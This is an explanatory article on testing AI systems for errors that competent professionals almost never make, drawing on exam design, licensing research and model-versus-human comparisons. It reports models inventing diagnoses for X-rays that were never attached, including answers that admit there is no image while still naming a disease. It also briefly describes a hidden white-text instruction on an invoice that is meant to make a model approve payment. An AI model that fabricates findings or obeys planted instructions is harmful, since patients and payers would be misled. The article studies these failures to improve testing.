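# Testing AI for errors no competent human professional would make

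## What exams, licences and hiring assume about human error

Testing artificial intelligence (AI) for errors that no competent professional would make means looking for mistakes that a qualified person would almost never make on a given task, but that an AI system makes often enough to matter. Exams, licences and job interviews contain very little that would catch such mistakes, because they were developed for human candidates. Human errors follow patterns that everyone knows from experience, and examiners rely on those patterns to keep tests short. They don't ask a candidate for a nursing licence whether a bed has a patient in it, because anyone who can work out a drug dose can tell.

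Most AI systems that now do professional work are language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and are then trained further to act as assistants. Many also accept images. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps, such as searching patient records and filing a report. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A prompt is the text and any images a user submits, and a run is one independent attempt by a model to respond to it. Because a model's output depends partly on chance, two runs on the same prompt can end differently.

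### An X-ray that nobody attached

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three leading models to diagnose medical images without attaching any. In one version of the prompt, the user was a 32-year-old Black man who wanted a description of his chest X-ray and a final diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 runs. None of the 77 accompanying explanations mentioned that there was no X-ray.

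Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, so the answer has some statistical basis. It is still unlikely to be right, because the disease is rare. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, cites a figure of fewer than 200,000 cases in the United States at any time. The answer is also absurd as a reading of an X-ray, since a radiologist with no image on the screen would ask where it was. Yet developers of models in this class report scores near or above those of human experts on medical benchmarks.

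The result has limits. Vohra's prompt began by stating that one image was attached, and it required the answer in a form with a diagnosis field, which the model could leave empty. The three models also behaved very differently. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every combination of patient and image type tested. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in at most about 6 runs out of 100 under any condition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time in 30 of 36 combinations, but for a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole" it returned melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it refused in all 100 runs, so a tester who used only "lesion" would have missed the error. Across roughly 11,700 responses, the models refused 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis the other 18%.

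The misleading line about an attachment does not account for the whole effect either. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, took questions about images in 20 subject areas, removed the images and added no instructions. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Developers can train much of this away, but only after someone finds the error. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a training recipe that included blank and wrong images cut the rate of such answers across ten models from 45–88% to 3–18%, and to zero for blank images, though the models then refused some questions when the image was fine. Newer models also make new errors. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, report that models capable of research-level mathematics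 still sometimes miscount how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

### Why exam writers leave out easy questions

The missing X-ray would not have become a scored question on an exam for medical students. NBME (2026), the board behind the US medical licensing questions, first puts each approved question onto real exam forms unscored. Its analysts then check that the question isn't unexpectedly easy or hard and that it helps to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. Every student would have written "there is no image", so the question would have failed both checks.

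Other testing bodies give figures for the same rule. Castle Worldwide (2017), a company that builds certification exams, recommends questions that between 30% and 92% of candidates get right, with a little room on either side. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a guide for medical educators, treats anything above 95% as too easy. The US nurse licensing exam, the NCLEX, goes further by adapting to each candidate. After every answer, a computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and then, according to NCSBN's *NCLEX Item Selection* (2013), picks a question that the candidate should have a 50% chance of answering correctly. Strong candidates therefore see few easy questions, which NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* lists as a benefit because easy questions "tell little" about them.

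The arithmetic behind this is short. In the Rasch model, the simplest statistical model for such tests, a candidate's ability θ and a question's difficulty b sit on one scale, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The information that one answer adds about a candidate's ability, θ, is p(1 − p), where p is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. When p is 99%, it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much. An examiner who wants a precise score from few questions will therefore drop the easy ones, which is good practice for human candidates.

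But the formula also assumes that one number can describe a candidate's whole ability. It therefore gives anyone with an even chance on a hard question a 95% chance on every question three units easier. Human abilities fit this assumption well enough for examiners to use the formula. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on how language models fail, says that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI systems. If that is right, an AI candidate most needs to be tested on the questions that exam writers discard.

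### What a credential, a licence and a job offer each do

An exam is only one part of how a society decides whom to trust with skilled work. A credential is a degree, certificate or exam pass that its holder can show to others as evidence. A licence is legal permission to practise, limited in scope, subject to conditions and revocable by the authority. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe the purpose of such oversight as ensuring that practitioners show a specific level of competence, above all to protect the public from harm. The terms overlap in use. Many American states, for example, require teachers to hold a certificate that functions as a licence.

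Hiring is a narrower judgement about whether this person can do this job in this place. Employers accept the licence as proof of qualification and add interviews, references and perhaps a sample of work. They continue to assess new staff after the start date, usually giving them simpler cases and a supervisor nearby at first. A probation period makes it easier to dismiss someone who proves unsuitable.

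Exams, licences and hiring all rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge about people. A firm hiring an accountant does not check that she will notice when a client has sent an empty folder. It can assume she will, so the time is better spent testing her on tax law.

### From a score to a decision

Specialists in educational measurement call the chain of reasoning from an exam score to a conclusion about work outside the exam a validity argument. The most widely used account in medical education comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) sets it out as four inferences, each of which can fail separately.

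- Scoring: the mark captures what the candidate did. A wrong answer key or a careless examiner breaks this link.
- Generalisation: the total reflects how the candidate would do across all the questions the exam could have contained. Test designers support it by sampling topics to a plan and asking enough questions.
- Extrapolation: performance in the test reflects performance in real life. The evidence here includes comparisons of novices with experts, and correlations with results at work.
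- Decision: the performance is a rational basis for what follows, such as granting a licence. This depends on the consequences, including the harm from passing the wrong people and from failing the right ones.

Cook and Hatala advise anyone who designs a test to write down its assumptions in advance, rank them by how doubtful they are and collect evidence on the most doubtful first. Someone designing a test for humans would never think to list the assumption that candidates will notice whether there is an X-ray. Cook and Hatala also point out that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, setting and group of people from which it came, so decades of data on medical students are evidence only about medical students. The Yale Review notes that human tests also assume the candidate has not memorised thousands of books and much of the internet.

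Asadi and colleagues built a model that shows how badly extrapolation can fail even when the steps before it hold. They trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading AI model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The marking was sound, and the score generalised to new questions of the same kind. The same score would justify some trust in a radiologist, but it had no bearing on whether the model could read X-rays, because the model could not take in images. It had learned patterns in the wording of the questions that pointed to the answers.

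### How well licensing scores predict patient outcomes

Even for people, licensing exam scores predict performance at work less well than the exams' prestige might suggest. The best evidence comes from American medicine, where researchers can link physicians' scores on the USMLE, the three-step exam for a US medical licence, to deaths among their patients. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) covers 150,907 patients whom 1,744 physicians treated in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals for five common conditions, including pneumonia and stroke. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, patients had 6% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) for each standard deviation increase in their physician's score, which is roughly the step from an average candidate to one ahead of 84% of the others.

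About 2.7% of the patients died, so a 6% cut in the odds means one or two fewer deaths per thousand. Differences between physicians accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' chances of dying, and differences between hospitals for about 12%. In the same statistical model, training at a medical school abroad was associated with 17% lower odds of death, a larger difference than that associated with one standard deviation in exam score.

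An earlier analysis by Norcini and colleagues gave a nearly identical figure, 5.51%, but it used the same hospital records and so adds little independent support. USMLE (2023) presented that paper as further backing for the exam's role in licensing, while The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) attacks it. A separate national study looked at 6,898 newly trained hospital physicians and 455,120 hospitalisations. Patients of physicians who scored in the top quarter on the specialist certification exam had 8% lower mortality within seven days, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths*. Supervisors' overall ratings of the same physicians during training showed no association with the outcomes. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), a press release from the board that sets the exam,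 describes "a straight line" from exam results to patient outcomes, though the difference in mortality is modest.

These studies are observational, and Abulela and colleagues did their work within NBME, which has a stake in the answer. Everyone in the data had passed the licensing exam, so the studies compare high passing scores with low ones. The people the exam kept out never treated patients, so no statistical adjustment can show how they would have done. Still, the scores explain so little of what happens to patients that they cannot be what makes a licensed physician reasonably safe. Much of that safety must come from years of supervised training, colleagues, hospital routines and the ordinary competence that every candidate has but the exam doesn't test.

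### How people go wrong

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason classified errors by where an action goes wrong. A slip is a good plan carried out badly, as when a nurse who knows which vial is right picks up the one next to it. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as a surgeon forgetting to remove a swab. In a mistake, the person acts as intended but the plan is wrong, because they applied a familiar rule to a case it did not fit, or had no rule to apply and reasoned from incomplete knowledge.

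In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe patterns that make human errors manageable. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and these mistakes cluster, so one wrong answer in calculus makes others likely. Mistakes are also more common when people are tired or distracted. People often admit what they don't know, so someone who is bad at calculus will tend to say "I don't know" when asked about it. Schneier and Sanders write that language models lack these patterns: their errors appear at seemingly random points across all topics, and a model sounds as confident when it is obviously wrong as when it is right.

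Reason's categories complicate the first of these claims. He classes errors at the edge of knowledge as mistakes. Slips and lapses mostly happen to skilled people during routine work, when their attention has wandered, and they can be absurd. Surgeons, for example, have operated on the wrong leg. People who manage the hard parts of a job do sometimes fail at the easy ones, but they tend to do so rarely and in a few familiar ways, and they usually see the error at once when a colleague points to it.

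Workplaces have built their safeguards around the ways people are known to err, and most of Schneier and Sanders's examples match a known weakness. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who repeat a task for too long get careless. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation to guard against slips, and count the instruments afterwards to guard against lapses. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction twice, on the assumption that a clerk is unlikely to make the same error in both places. Appeal courts put a case before different judges, who have no attachment to the original reasoning. None of these safeguards includes confirming that the patient exists, because competent professionals don't get that wrong.

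Schneier and Sanders support their essay with examples rather than measurements, and they qualify their thesis. Small changes in wording can cause large changes in a model's answers, but also in people's answers to opinion polls. Some models lose track of the middle of a long document, as a tired reader might. People also sometimes make random, incomprehensible errors, but Schneier and Sanders argue that such errors are rare, often signal a more serious problem, and tend to keep a person out of positions of responsibility.

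### Five premises behind human testing

Put together, these habits amount to an argument. A person who has passed a demanding exam may practise without any test of the easy parts of the job, because:

1. Success on hard tasks implies success on easy ones. This is what allows an exam to be short, and the Rasch model has it built in. GPT-5.4 could discuss sarcoidosis competently and still not register that it had no X-ray to discuss.

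2. Errors give warning. A person out of their depth hesitates, asks for help or gets several related things wrong, so a supervisor has time to step in. In GPT-5.4's 77 invented diagnoses nothing in the explanation would have alerted a reader.

3. Practitioners fail independently. If two radiologists each overlook a given sign once in a hundred films, and for unrelated reasons, both will overlook it once in ten thousand. A second opinion is worth paying for on those terms. When the second reader is another copy of the same model, the figure may stay close to one in a hundred.

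4. Existing checks catch what remains. Reviewers know what human errors look like and where to find them. Claude's melanoma answers show how a check can miss: in 62 of the 94, the explanation conceded that there was no image while the diagnosis field named a disease anyway. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have counted those 62 as refusals, and hospital software that read only the field would have received a diagnosis.

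5. Sanctions deter carelessness. A physician who skips a check risks a lawsuit, a reputation and the licence itself, and that prospect does some of the work that no exam can do. A regulator can threaten the company that sells a model or the hospital that uses it, but the model has no livelihood to lose.

When one premise fails, the others can partly make up for it. Experts already violate the first premise when they slip, and hospitals cope because colleagues fail at different moments and someone counts the surgical instruments. An AI system that sometimes failed at easy tasks would likewise be tolerable if its errors came with a warning or a second reader could reliably catch them. A system is dangerous when several premises fail on the same input.

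## What counts as an error no competent professional would make

A non-human error is one that competent professionals almost never make on a given task under given conditions, but that an AI system makes at a rate that matters. Anyone who wants to apply this to a real case has to settle four things:

- the task, including which outcomes count as the error
- the reference population, meaning the people whose performance sets the standard
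- the working conditions, such as time, tools and fatigue
- two thresholds, one that the human error rate must stay below and one that the system's error rate must exceed

An error is non-human if the rate at which the reference population makes it under the chosen conditions, h, is below a threshold a, and the system's rate, m, is above a threshold b, where b is at least as large as a. Setting b well above a excludes trivial differences. If both thresholds were 1%, an error that people made 0.9% of the time and a model made 1.1% of the time would qualify, even though the difference is too small for an employer to notice.

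The missing X-ray in Vohra's experiment is an example. Suppose the task is to diagnose a patient from a chest X-ray, and the error is naming a disease when there is no X-ray. The reference population is practising radiologists working at an ordinary workstation and free to reply that the image is missing. The thresholds are 1% and 5%. GPT-5.4 made the error in 77 of 100 runs, which puts its true rate on that prompt at roughly 68% to 84%, far above 5%.

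Now suppose that radiologists faced the same empty request 300 times and never invented a diagnosis. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a rule of thumb from drug safety. If an event never occurs in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. For 300 cases that is 1%, so the error would just qualify. If only 20 radiologists had answered, all of them correctly, the upper limit would be 15%, and a tester could not rule out that one radiologist in ten invents diagnoses too.

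Nobody believes that one in ten professionals makes such an error, and for absurd errors we will usually have to rely on common knowledge instead of measurement. This becomes harder to avoid as systems handle more cases. If a system reads a million X-rays a year and makes an absurd error on one in 10,000, it affects 100 patients a year, which may well matter to a hospital. We would need about 30,000 error-free answers from professionals to show that they make the same error less often than that.

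### Which people, and under what conditions

Most published human baselines have far fewer than 300 answers per question. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score but not the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for participants.

A large gap between people and models can be based on very few people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) compares six leading models of the time with three people on 85 visual problems. The people averaged 96.1% and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. That gap is too wide to be chance, but it doesn't show that people almost never fail. On problems about counting tangled loops, every model scored zero and the people made no mistakes. But three people answering five problems each give only 15 answers,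 so the human error rate could still be nearly 20%. People also make mistakes on elementary questions. Kelly and colleagues discarded the questions that people found hard from their benchmark, and people still got the remaining ones wrong 9.2% of the time.

Human error rates also depend heavily on test conditions. Kang and colleagues asked people 960 questions about images in four settings. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after the image. Accuracy on the same questions ranged from 66.9% in the hardest setting to 81.0% in the easiest, and on one benchmark the difference reached 24 percentage points. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse of the image, and six beat the people who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time.

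The natural baseline for professional work is performance under the conditions professionals actually face, including the tenth hour of a night shift in hospitals that have them. A tester who imagines a rested expert with unlimited time will classify too many errors as non-human. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for this habit of judging non-human performance against an inflated idea of human competence. The textbook chapter on testing in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns about standards that people would not meet either.

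The comparison must also be fair to the system. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment in which people outperformed language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. That is a good reason not to conclude that the models lacked the ability. But if a hospital's staff will never write worked examples into their prompts, its patients will still face the errors that such examples would prevent.

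*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with people, recommends using a representative sample of adults who have at least completed upper secondary education. That sample is adequate for testing whether an AI notices that an image is missing, but it is the wrong one for most claims about professionals. For example, many adults would confuse two drugs with similar names, while a pharmacist who did so regularly would lose their job.

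### What the term does not cover

Errors no competent professional would make can be rare or severe, but they don't have to be. GPT-5.4's invented diagnoses were very frequent, and a model that miscounts coffee mugs may be making a strange error that harms nobody. A severe error can also be of a familiar kind, such as a surgeon cutting an artery.

Negligence is a legal judgement that someone failed to take the care they owed to another person. An accountant who skips a reconciliation to get home early may be negligent, but accountants do this often enough that it counts as a human error. When a model makes an error, only the company that built it or the professional who relied on it can be negligent, and neither may have been.

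Fabrication means presenting made-up content as real. Many of the best-known model errors are fabrications, but people also fabricate, usually on purpose, as when an employee invents expenses. A model can err without fabricating anything, for example by accurately describing the wrong patient's X-ray.

Failures under deliberate attack should be treated separately because an opponent chooses the input. For example, a fraudster might hide an instruction to approve payment in white text on an invoice. A clerk reading the printed page wouldn't see it, so clerks don't make the model's error. But how often the model makes this error depends on how hard fraudsters try, which a test on ordinary invoices can't measure. When testers describe the working conditions, they should therefore state whether an attacker is present.

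The definition also excludes tasks that no human can do, because the human error rate on them is not below the threshold. For example, a model's failure to predict next year's exchange rates doesn't count, because no economist can predict them either.

### Four hard cases

The definition classifies errors by rate, so an error that competent professionals occasionally make can still be non-human when an AI system makes it. Competent surgeons, for example, do occasionally operate on the wrong leg. Suppose, for illustration, that they do this once in 100,000 operations, and that an AI system for planning operations chooses the wrong leg once in 20. The system's error is then non-human, but its familiar form is still useful in practice because the hospital already guards against it by having someone write on the correct leg. This is a reason to record a system's whole error profile, including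 the form its errors take, as well as how many of them are non-human.

When a lawyer files a brief with citations invented by a chatbot, there are two errors to classify, the chatbot's and the lawyer's. The chatbot was asked to find relevant cases. A lawyer who does that by hand may cite the wrong page or misread a judgment, but practically never invents a case by accident, with a plausible name, court and date. If the chatbot does so often enough, its error is non-human. The lawyer was supposed to check the brief before filing it. Busy people skip checks and trust what looks right, so the lawyer's error is human, and possibly negligent. It was also easy to make, because before chatbots a lawyer had little reason to wonder whether a cited case existed.

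Whether a competent professional could miscount by one depends on the task. Anyone may lose count of 60 cells under a microscope, but a radiologist who counts three kidneys in a patient with two has made a very odd mistake. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, the three people tested got a fifth of the answers wrong on one counting task and none wrong on several others. A tester therefore has to specify how many objects there are, how long people have to count them and how large a miscount must be to matter.

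Millière and Rathkopf discuss a case in which poor counting may have been mistaken for poor reasoning. Language models did worse on certain letter puzzles when researchers scrambled the alphabet, and some took this as evidence that the models could not reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version required counting positions, which the models did badly without tools, so the failure was weak evidence about analogical reasoning. The cause of the failure matters to a psychologist who wants to infer a missing ability, but a laboratory that needs the count gets a wrong number either way.

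The last case is a correct answer that a system reaches by a strange method. If the task is only to give the answer, there is no error. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the strange method need not be a bad sign. A model that learned a general method of addition quite unlike the human one would still be able to add, whereas a model that had only memorised an enormous table of sums would fail on sums outside the table. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method lacks generality merely because people don't use it.

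How a model reaches its answer does matter when the task includes giving reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on the exam that allocates specialist training posts to doctors in Spain. Three would have ranked high enough to choose among 41 to 43 of some 45 specialties. Another language model then compared the models' reasons with physicians' published commentary on 108 questions. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers came with an unsound reason for rejecting at least one of the wrong options. Two of the models could also process images, and their accuracy on 171 questions with clinical images did not change when the researchers removed or replaced the images.

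A candidate who only has to mark an option loses no points for unsound reasons. If a hospital used the same model to explain to junior doctors why a drug was unsuitable, every unsound reason would be an error in itself. It is less clear whether these would be non-human errors, since the researchers graded only the models' reasons, and medical students also reject wrong options for bad reasons.

### Keystone questions

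*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formally explains why people trust a short exam, even though right answers can have wrong reasons behind them. Take the concept of a haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels every string in X as valid or invalid, and only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. A student who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 has a different f, and all her haikus will be wrong in the same way.

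X is too large for an examiner to test in full. But people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, so the set of interpretations that people might hold, F_h, is small. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone set S as a minimal set of strings such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*. A person who gets all the keystone questions right therefore cannot have misunderstood the concept. If 5-8-5 and "any three short lines" were the only mistakes people made about haikus, a correct definition would rule out both, and the examiner could stop testing.

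Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models might hold. The keystone questions remain a valid test for models if every interpretation in F_l also belongs to F_h. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model may answer every question in S correctly while its f differs from f\*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and they call each string that such a model gets wrong a potemkin. In their opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, fails to produce a rhyme when asked to use it, and then correctly judges that its own words do not rhyme.

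The keystone argument is more general than the Rasch model because it requires only a short list of the ways candidates go wrong, not a single scale of ability.

### How often models failed to use what they could define

To measure potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used a concept's definition as its keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined.

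| Task | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 27.5% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Produce an example that meets set constraints | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report 0.55 for the first task because they double the error rate on yes-or-no tasks, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. They also had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept and then classify them in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a third test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. The grade was wrong in 31% of cases.

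The weak point is the claim about people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They simulated longer keystone sets, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, and found that its performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. But they did not test people on the tasks. Their evidence that people would succeed is a selection of model errors that they judged nobody who understood the concept would make.

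Some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One was to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs in a two-player game, with every number different and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. An economics student who can define Pareto optimality could easily get that wrong at the first attempt. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every request to construct a game theory example, while Claude 3.5 failed no request to construct or edit an example of a psychological bias, so the averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

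Other items are matters of judgement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a public display of the data, includes a Reddit post by a woman whose husband won't eat the cake she made. The model had to add one line of dialogue to make it obvious that she didn't show the IKEA effect, the tendency to overvalue what one has made, and no recorded answer passed.

The LessWrong post also objects that the doubling inflates the results. The classification figure is easy to misread, but the post halves the other two figures too, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled, and so gets error rates of about 20% instead of the correct 40%. Its author still doubts that people would fail even 20–30% of the time. That is probably right for the simpler items, but the experiment measures the definition's m and leaves its h to intuition. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates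 are weak evidence about current ones. The formal argument does not depend on the rates. It is that a score on a human exam proves a model's understanding only if the model has no misunderstandings that people don't have.

### Measuring AI against people

The definition of non-human error and the keystone argument both use people as the standard. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe jaggedness, a profile of ability that looks uneven when measured against human ability, as an "inherently anthropocentric concept". People's abilities are uneven too, and so are the average abilities of whole populations. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth, even though its abilities might look uneven to another kind of mind.

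Their proposed measure builds this in. For each task i, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

They cap the result, for instance at 3 and −3, and define the jaggedness index J as the standard deviation of the z values across tasks. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives J = 1.50. For the newer Gemini 3 Pro, J falls to 0.91. The mathematics average comes from a group they describe as experts, so using an average for all adults instead would change J even if the model stayed the same.

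Non-human errors depend on the comparison group in the same way. Suppose radiologists relied on AI reports so much that they signed them without opening the image. Their own rate of diagnosing without looking at an image would rise, and once it passed the human threshold, the error would no longer count as non-human, even though the model was the same and patients were no safer. A tester can guard against this by fixing the reference population at a date, or by taking it from hospitals that don't use the system. People also make errors that models avoid. Each of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited viewing time.

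The jaggedness index cannot replace a count of non-human errors. A system three standard deviations worse than people at everything would have J = 0 but make non-human errors constantly, while one that matched people on nine tasks and far surpassed them on a tenth would have J = 0.9 and might make none. The index is also least informative on the easiest tasks. When nearly everyone succeeds, σ is close to zero, so a model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right only 5% of the time can both reach the cap of −3.

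Morris and colleagues defend the human baseline on practical grounds, since many worries about safety and usability come from differences between what people and models can do. The same reasoning applies to non-human errors, because existing safeguards developed around human ones. They expect jaggedness to last, but allow that it may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it was relatively bad at.

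## Whether models fail on the same questions, and in the same way, as people

The first premise of human testing is that success on hard tasks implies success on easy ones. This holds for an AI system only if the questions people find easy are easy for the system too. Researchers have checked this by comparing which questions people and models get wrong. They have also compared the wrong answers themselves, which is a separate comparison because two candidates can fail the same question with different answers, or make the same kind of mistake on different questions.

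### How researchers compare difficulty

Difficulty agreement is the rank correlation between the questions that people find hard and those that models find hard. The usual measure is Spearman's ρ. A researcher ranks n questions from easiest to hardest for people, ranks them again for models, and notes the difference d between each question's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

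ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It depends only on the order, so a model that makes half as many errors as people can still have a ρ of 1.

This makes ρ poorly suited to finding absurd failures. Suppose a model orders 100 questions exactly as people do, except that the question people find easiest is the one it fails most often. That question's ranks differ by 99 and the other 99 questions each shift by one, so Σd² is 9,900 and ρ is still 0.94. A low ρ can also be harmless. A model that correctly answers the questions people find hardest and makes its few errors elsewhere will agree poorly with people. The questions that matter for testing are those that are easy for people and hard for the model.

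The Rasch model calculates a candidate's chance of answering a question correctly from the candidate's ability θ and the question's difficulty b. Examiners estimate b from the answers of a particular population, so an estimate based on people can be wrong for AI models. Suppose a question has a difficulty of −3 for people and 1 for AI models on a shared scale. A person with an ability of 1 would answer it correctly 98% of the time, and an AI model with the same ability 50% of the time. An examiner who knew only the difficulty for people would expect 98% from both.

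Both of these methods pool many test-takers. To compare one person with one model, researchers can use error consistency, which Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced in 2020 to compare people with image-recognition networks. It corrects for the agreement that any two accurate candidates would reach by chance. If the two are both right or both wrong on a share c of the questions, and unrelated errors would produce a share e, then

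κ = (c − e) / (1 − e).

If a person gets 90 of 100 questions right, a model gets 80 right, and their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 72 questions and both wrong on 2, so the expected agreement e is 0.74. If seven of the person's ten errors fall on questions the model also misses, they agree on 84 questions and κ is 0.38. Newer work on language models also starts by comparing errors question by question. But κ counts two wrong answers as agreement whether or not they match.

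### Licensing questions and school exams

The best data on exam questions come from *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared 21 models with students on four exams. One set consisted of 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students.

Li and colleagues measured both how hard models predict questions will be for students and how hard the questions are for the models themselves. For the first measure, they showed a model each question with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find it. For the second, they had all 21 models answer the questions without seeing the correct answers, then fitted a Rasch model to the results, treating each model as a student. They then correlated each measure with the students' actual results.

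| Exam | ρ with students, predicted (average model) | ρ with students, experienced | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
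| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

Experienced difficulty matches students about as well as the average model's predicted difficulty does, but less well than the predictions of the best models, such as GPT-5, which reached 0.36 on the medical questions. Li and colleagues write that experienced difficulty matches students even less well than predicted difficulty, which is true only in comparison with the best predictors.

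The last two columns show that the correlation of 0.13 on the medical exam is weaker evidence against the first premise than it seems. Models disagreed with students mainly because the models found the hard questions easy. In the easiest third, there was no question that most models got wrong. The correlation is also fragile because, for about three-quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly. The order of difficulty among those questions therefore depends on whether zero, one or two models got them wrong, and the 21 included some weak models, such as Llama 2.

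This is the strongest evidence that models are less strange than their reputation suggests, at least on licensing questions, but it has two gaps. Exam writers had already removed the questions that every student gets right, so "easy" means easy for a hard exam. A question also counted as a failure only when more than half of the models missed it, so an absurd error that only one model made would not show up.

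Testers still have to ask people to find out which questions people find easy, even though using models as test-takers could save money. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer the medical questions as a weak student would, its accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%. Models' difficulty ratings also barely predicted their own errors. When a model had answered one question wrongly and another correctly, it had rated the first as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models used as test-takers can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

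Evidence from professional tasks is scarcer. Marking schoolchildren's short answers comes close to one, and *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that agreement between human markers on a question does not reliably predict how well models match their marks. Models struggle with some questions that people mark consistently, for example where the child's writing is messy. But markers can also disagree because the marking scheme is vague, so their disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

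### Puzzles that people and models both attempt

Puzzles leave more room for error than exams that models have nearly mastered. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

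People solved 59.9% of the 400 puzzles at the first attempt. Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, solved 80.6%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 72.3%, 51.0% and 25.0% at high, medium and low reasoning effort. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each of these four model configurations, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the configurations themselves.

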